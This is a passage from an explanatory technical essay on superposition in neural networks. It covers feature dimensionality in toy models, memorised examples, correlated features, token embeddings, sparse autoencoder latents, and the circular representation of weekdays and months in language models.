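Scherlis and colleagues gave their network a calculation to perform instead of a list to reconstruct. The target is a single number, y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network compresses the features to m hidden numbers, squares each of them, and outputs the sum plus a bias. If the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the bias takes its best value, the expected loss is

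(k − 1) Σᵢ (nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where nᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² and k is the average of xᵢ⁴. Sparser features have a larger k. For values spread evenly on both sides of zero, k = 9/(5(1 − S)), which is 18 at S = 0.9.

The second sum penalises positive and negative inner products equally. It also has a simple form in terms of dimensionality. The squared inner products of Wᵢ with all the feature vectors, including itself, add up to nᵢ²/Dᵢ, so the loss equals

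(k − 1) Σᵢ (nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ nᵢ²(1/Dᵢ − 1).

Two arrangements with the same lengths and dimensionalities therefore have the same loss. Six equally important features in three dimensions can form three digons or any other tight frame of six equal-length vectors without changing the loss, because every feature has D = 1/2 in all of them. Few tight frames split into orthogonal parts, so training has no tendency to produce the digons. In these networks, all the partly represented features ended up in one large block.

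The same formula explains why capacity can vary continuously. If each vector has its best length, a small increase in Dᵢ lowers the loss at the rate

2[(k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)Dᵢ + 2)]².

When k is above 3, this benefit shrinks as Dᵢ grows, and the best allocation divides capacity so that every partly represented feature would gain equally from a little more. When k is below 3, the benefit grows with Dᵢ, so each feature gets either a whole dimension or none. A single block can achieve any of these allocations.

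The table applies the solution of Scherlis and colleagues to six features in three dimensions at S = 0.9. Five features have importance 1, and the importance of the sixth varies.

| Importance of the sixth feature | Its dimensionality | Dimensionality of each other feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 or less | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
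| 2.13 or more | 1 | 0.40 |

No fraction is favoured over its neighbours. If all the features are equally important, each gets the fraction m/n, so a scatter plot would show a single line, and its position would depend on the number of features.

The experiments do not quite support attributing the difference to the activation function. Scherlis and colleagues also trained their model with ReLU and with GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, and the sixth feature's capacity followed the same general pattern in all three cases. In Elhage and colleagues' model, however, capacity stayed close to 1/2 over a large range of conditions. The position of the ReLU probably matters more than its presence. In Elhage and colleagues' model, it acts on each feature's own output and can remove negative interference there. In Scherlis and colleagues' model, it acts on the hidden numbers, which the network then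 adds together, so no step removes the interference from an individual feature's output.

Scherlis and colleagues offer another reason. A single block ties each vector's length to its dimensionality, which suits their model but may be too restrictive for the ReLU model. Small blocks loosen this tie, which may matter when features differ in importance. This explains little in the uniform case, where the stored vectors have similar lengths anyway. The sign of the interference is the better explanation there.

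### Polygons made of training examples

Henighan and colleagues kept the original architecture but limited the number of training examples, T. Their inputs had 10,000 features with S = 0.999, so about ten were active in each example, and they rescaled every input to length 1. Most of their networks had two hidden dimensions.

With few examples, the columns of W were scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors of the training examples, hᵢ = WXᵢ, formed a regular polygon with T corners, one for each training example. Henighan and colleagues measured the dimensionality of each example with the usual formula, replacing feature vectors with hidden vectors and summing over training examples instead of features. For a regular polygon in two dimensions, this gives D = 2/T, which is 1/2 for four examples, 2/5 for five, and 0.02 for a hundred. The researcher sets these values by choosing the dataset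 size, so a match with the original fractions has no special meaning.

A polygon with any number of corners can work here because an example always has the same strength. Suppose no two examples share an active feature, which is nearly true of such sparse data, and the hidden vectors have length r. If a feature has the value a in example j, its output when the input is example i is a(hᵢ·hⱼ) before the bias. A bias of −ar² cos(360°/T) is just enough to bring that output to zero when the input is a neighbouring example. The feature's output for its own example is then ar²(1 − cos(360°/T)), which equals a if r² = 1/(1 − cos(360°/T)). The required length is 1.2 for five examples and about 22 for a hundred. An ordinary feature can take any value between 0 and 1, so a bias strong enough to cancel interference from its neighbours also removes its own weak signals. Polygons with many corners are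 therefore much less accurate for features than for examples.

When the dataset is small, the examples' dimensionalities follow 2/T and the features' dimensionalities are small. Beyond about 700 examples, the polygon breaks down, and for a while neither set of dimensionalities shows a clear pattern. The error on new data also rises in this range. From about 5,000 examples, five features form a pentagon, and the other features and the examples have small dimensionalities. Most examples contain at most one of the five features, so their hidden vectors also lie along the pentagon's directions.

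Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment and found the same three stages, but the pentagon appeared only at about 20,000 examples. He then varied the sparsity and the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Networks with two hidden dimensions began to learn features once each feature had occurred about ten times in the data, whatever the weight decay. In another run, he included one example five times in a dataset of 30,000. That example occupied one corner of the pentagon and features occupied the other four, so a polygon in a trained network can contain memorised examples as well as features.

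### Unequal frequencies and correlated features

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained toy models in which a few features were common and most were rare. They changed the optimiser to pull every feature vector towards length 1, so that the network stored all the features.

Roughly m²/2 features had vectors longer than 1. The average squared overlap between these vectors was close to the minimum, which vectors reach when they form a tight frame with inner products of equal size. Such a frame has no orthogonal pairs, so it is a single factor. With 30 dimensions and 450 vectors, each would have D = 30/450, or about 0.07, and the remaining features would lower this further. The modified optimiser prevented the network from leaving features out, so the experiment does not show what unequal frequencies alone would do.

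In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained the ReLU model on 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle, so that each feature occurred most often with its neighbours. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the network arranged the features in the same circular order as a linear network would. With six to ten dimensions, it formed digons, and with 12 it gave every feature its own dimension.

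The paper describes these arrangements through inner products, but their dimensionalities are easy to calculate. In the linear solution, 12 features on a circle in two dimensions each have D = 1/6, while six digons in six dimensions give each feature D = 1/2. The familiar 1/2 returns when the network has enough dimensions to separate correlated features.

The circle works because interference can be useful. If December and Christmas often appear in the same text, a positive inner product lets each word help reconstruct the other. The linear solution also uses smaller weights. Its squared feature lengths add up to only m, compared with about d when all d features are stored at full length, so weight decay favours it. Prieto and colleagues found both effects when they trained the model to reconstruct which of 10,000 words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. With 200 dimensions, words with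 related meanings formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay.

In such a network, Dᵢ no longer measures only crowding, because every overlap lowers it, including overlaps that improve the feature's reconstruction.

### Token vectors in language models

A language model stores a vector for each token, which is a word or piece of a word, and researchers can list all of these vectors. Many models have more than 50,000 tokens but only a few thousand dimensions or fewer. Researchers can treat the tokens as features, although a model presumably represents many things besides single tokens.

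The limit on total dimensionality rules out much of the toy model's pattern. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 token vectors, so the average dimensionality of those vectors is at most 768/50,000, or about 0.015. At most 2,048 of them could have D = 3/8 or higher, even if the rest had D = 0.

Liu and colleagues measured overlaps in the output layers of models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families. After they scaled the token vectors to length 1, the average squared inner product fell roughly in proportion to 1/m. Random directions would give an average squared inner product of 1/m and an average dimensionality close to the limit. But a few hundred digons would barely change an average over all pairs, so this result is little evidence about small groups.

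Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, calculated the cosine for every pair of input token vectors in 13 models. The average was positive in every model, ranging from 0.02 to 0.53, and Luisto describes strongly negative values as apparently "unheard of". This is evidence against digons, but a histogram of all the cosines is a poor way to find them, because 768 dimensions can hold at most 768 mutually orthogonal digons, among more than a billion pairs of tokens. A better test would find the most negative cosine for each token.

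Luisto's figures also show how much a shared direction affects dimensionality. In the smallest GPT-2, the cosines average 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the average squared cosine is about 0.076, nearly sixty times 1/768. If all the vectors had the same length, a typical token would have D ≈ 0.0003, and the total would be about 13 instead of 768. This is hard to reconcile with the result of Liu and colleagues, since GPT-2 uses the same token vectors for input and output. Subtracting the average vector before calculating the cosines would remove most of the gap. The choice of whether to subtract it can change estimates of Dᵢ in a language model by a factor of ten or more.

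### Opposite pairs in sparse autoencoders

To study features other than tokens, researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which extract candidate features from a model's activations. An SAE is a second network that reconstructs the activations using many more hidden units, called latents, than the model has dimensions. Only a few latents are active at a time. Each has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction.

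Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found many nearly opposite pairs in SAEs trained on GPT-2 and on Google's Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they multiplied its encoder cosine with another latent by its decoder cosine with the same latent, and took the largest product over all possible partners. Two exactly opposite latents score 1. Most latents that were active on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9. (Two identical latents would also score 1, but the researchers found no such duplicates.)

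These pairs resemble digons but differ in two ways. Digons in the toy model contain sparse features, while the SAE pairs were most common among the most frequently active latents. A digon also stores two independent features, while an SAE pair may represent one quantity that can be positive or negative. A latent's activity cannot fall below zero, so the SAE needs two latents to cover both directions of a line.

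The lines seem to come from the language model rather than from SAE training. When Sun and colleagues removed the subspace of the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE, very few dense latents appeared. But they did not test whether each pair was orthogonal to everything else, as D = 1/2 requires. One of their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 latents in 2,304 dimensions, so the average dimensionality of its decoder vectors can be at most about 0.14.

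SAEs can also make digons hard to detect. Bal trained two SAEs on a toy model whose features were known and found five cases in which one latent matched both members of a digon. In one case, the latent's direction matched both features almost perfectly, with opposite signs, but the latent was active whenever one feature was present and never for the other. Counting pairs of opposite decoder vectors would have missed this digon. In Gemma, the same method may also count pairs where the model has only one feature.

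### Why nobody has a reliable value of Dᵢ

One could still put an SAE's decoder vectors into the formula for Dᵢ. The result would depend heavily on the SAE, because the researcher chooses its number of latents, and doubling that number halves the highest possible average Dᵢ. If an SAE splits each feature of a digon into two identical latents, the line has four vectors, each with D = 1/4. If the SAE misses features that overlap with the digon, the dimensionality comes out too high.

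*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares the overlaps in two SAEs for Google's Gemini, using 22 latents that respond to words beginning with "a" or with particular pairs of letters starting with "a". The median cosine between their decoder vectors was 0.14 in the SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the one with 131,072. The larger SAE also allowed twice as many latents to be active at once, so size may not be the only cause of the difference.

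The toy model has a single vector for each feature, but an SAE has an encoder vector and a decoder vector that can differ, so it is unclear which to use to compute a feature's dimensionality. According to *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), the cosine between them averages about 0.8 in SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, falls to about 0.55 in early layers, and is lower still for Llama 3.1 8B.

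A good score on standard tests also doesn't establish that an SAE has found the model's own features. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions stayed close to their random starting values did almost as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations. A random dictionary would be a useful control for any estimate of Dᵢ.

Even with a perfect list of features, their dimensionalities might not cluster at the same fractions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that the toy model's measure of dimensions per feature was designed for features of equal importance. The paper instead uses the entropy of an SAE's activity to estimate how many features a network effectively uses, which gives one number for a whole layer rather than a value for each feature. In a language model, frequent features would presumably get larger shares than rare ones, and related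 features may overlap because they are related. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found that latents with more similar decoder vectors also tended to have more similar meanings, with a rank correlation of 0.42.

### Days of the week on a circle

Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two reasons for features to share a subspace. Incidental sharing saves room. For example, a model can use the same dimensions for marine biology and abstract algebra without much confusion because the two rarely come up together. In structural sharing, the arrangement of the features carries information, as when the days of the week lie in order on a circle.

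In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped SAE latents with similar decoder vectors and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In some groups, the reconstructed activations for the days or the months formed a circle in calendar order.

Under one definition, a representation with several dimensions is more than a collection of simpler features only if no rotation or shift lets it be split into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A triangle whose three corners are active only one at a time fails this test. When the data are very sparse, most of the toy model's shapes fail in the same way, so they are ways of fitting simpler features into fewer dimensions. The days of the week came much closer to passing than typical groups of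 latents did.

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use the circles to solve problems in modular arithmetic, such as finding the day that comes a certain number of days after another. When the researchers changed the circular part of the activations, the answers changed as expected from the circle.

If seven vectors of equal length formed a regular heptagon with no overlap from other features, each would have D = 2/7. Twelve such vectors for the months would each have D = 1/6. Neither value is among the toy model's clusters, and Engels and colleagues did not measure either. Their circles consist of reconstructed activations, which can come from many overlapping latents, so there may be no set of exactly seven feature vectors to put into the formula. The shape is also closer to a cone than a flat circle, because the activations vary in strength along a third dimension.

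Their simplest grouping method could not have found most of the toy model's shapes. It connects two latents only if the cosine between them is above a positive threshold. All the cosines within a digon, triangle or tetrahedron are negative, so the method would break these shapes into single vectors. A search for toy-model polytopes would also have to connect latents with large negative cosines.

Compression can nevertheless produce a meaningful arrangement. When Prieto and colleagues trained their autoencoder on Wikipedia text, the vectors for the months formed a circle, although the network only had to reconstruct which words were present. The same circle appeared in the raw word counts, because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages. A circle alone therefore does not show that a model calculates with it, which is why the intervention experiments matter.

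Dimensionality cannot distinguish the two kinds of sharing. If the days of the week form a regular heptagon, swapping Monday and Thursday breaks the calendar order but leaves every Dᵢ unchanged. Ivanov and colleagues propose studying whole subspaces through the frame operator instead. Their method recovers the full geometry only if the network makes full use of its dimensions, a condition they have confirmed only in toy models.
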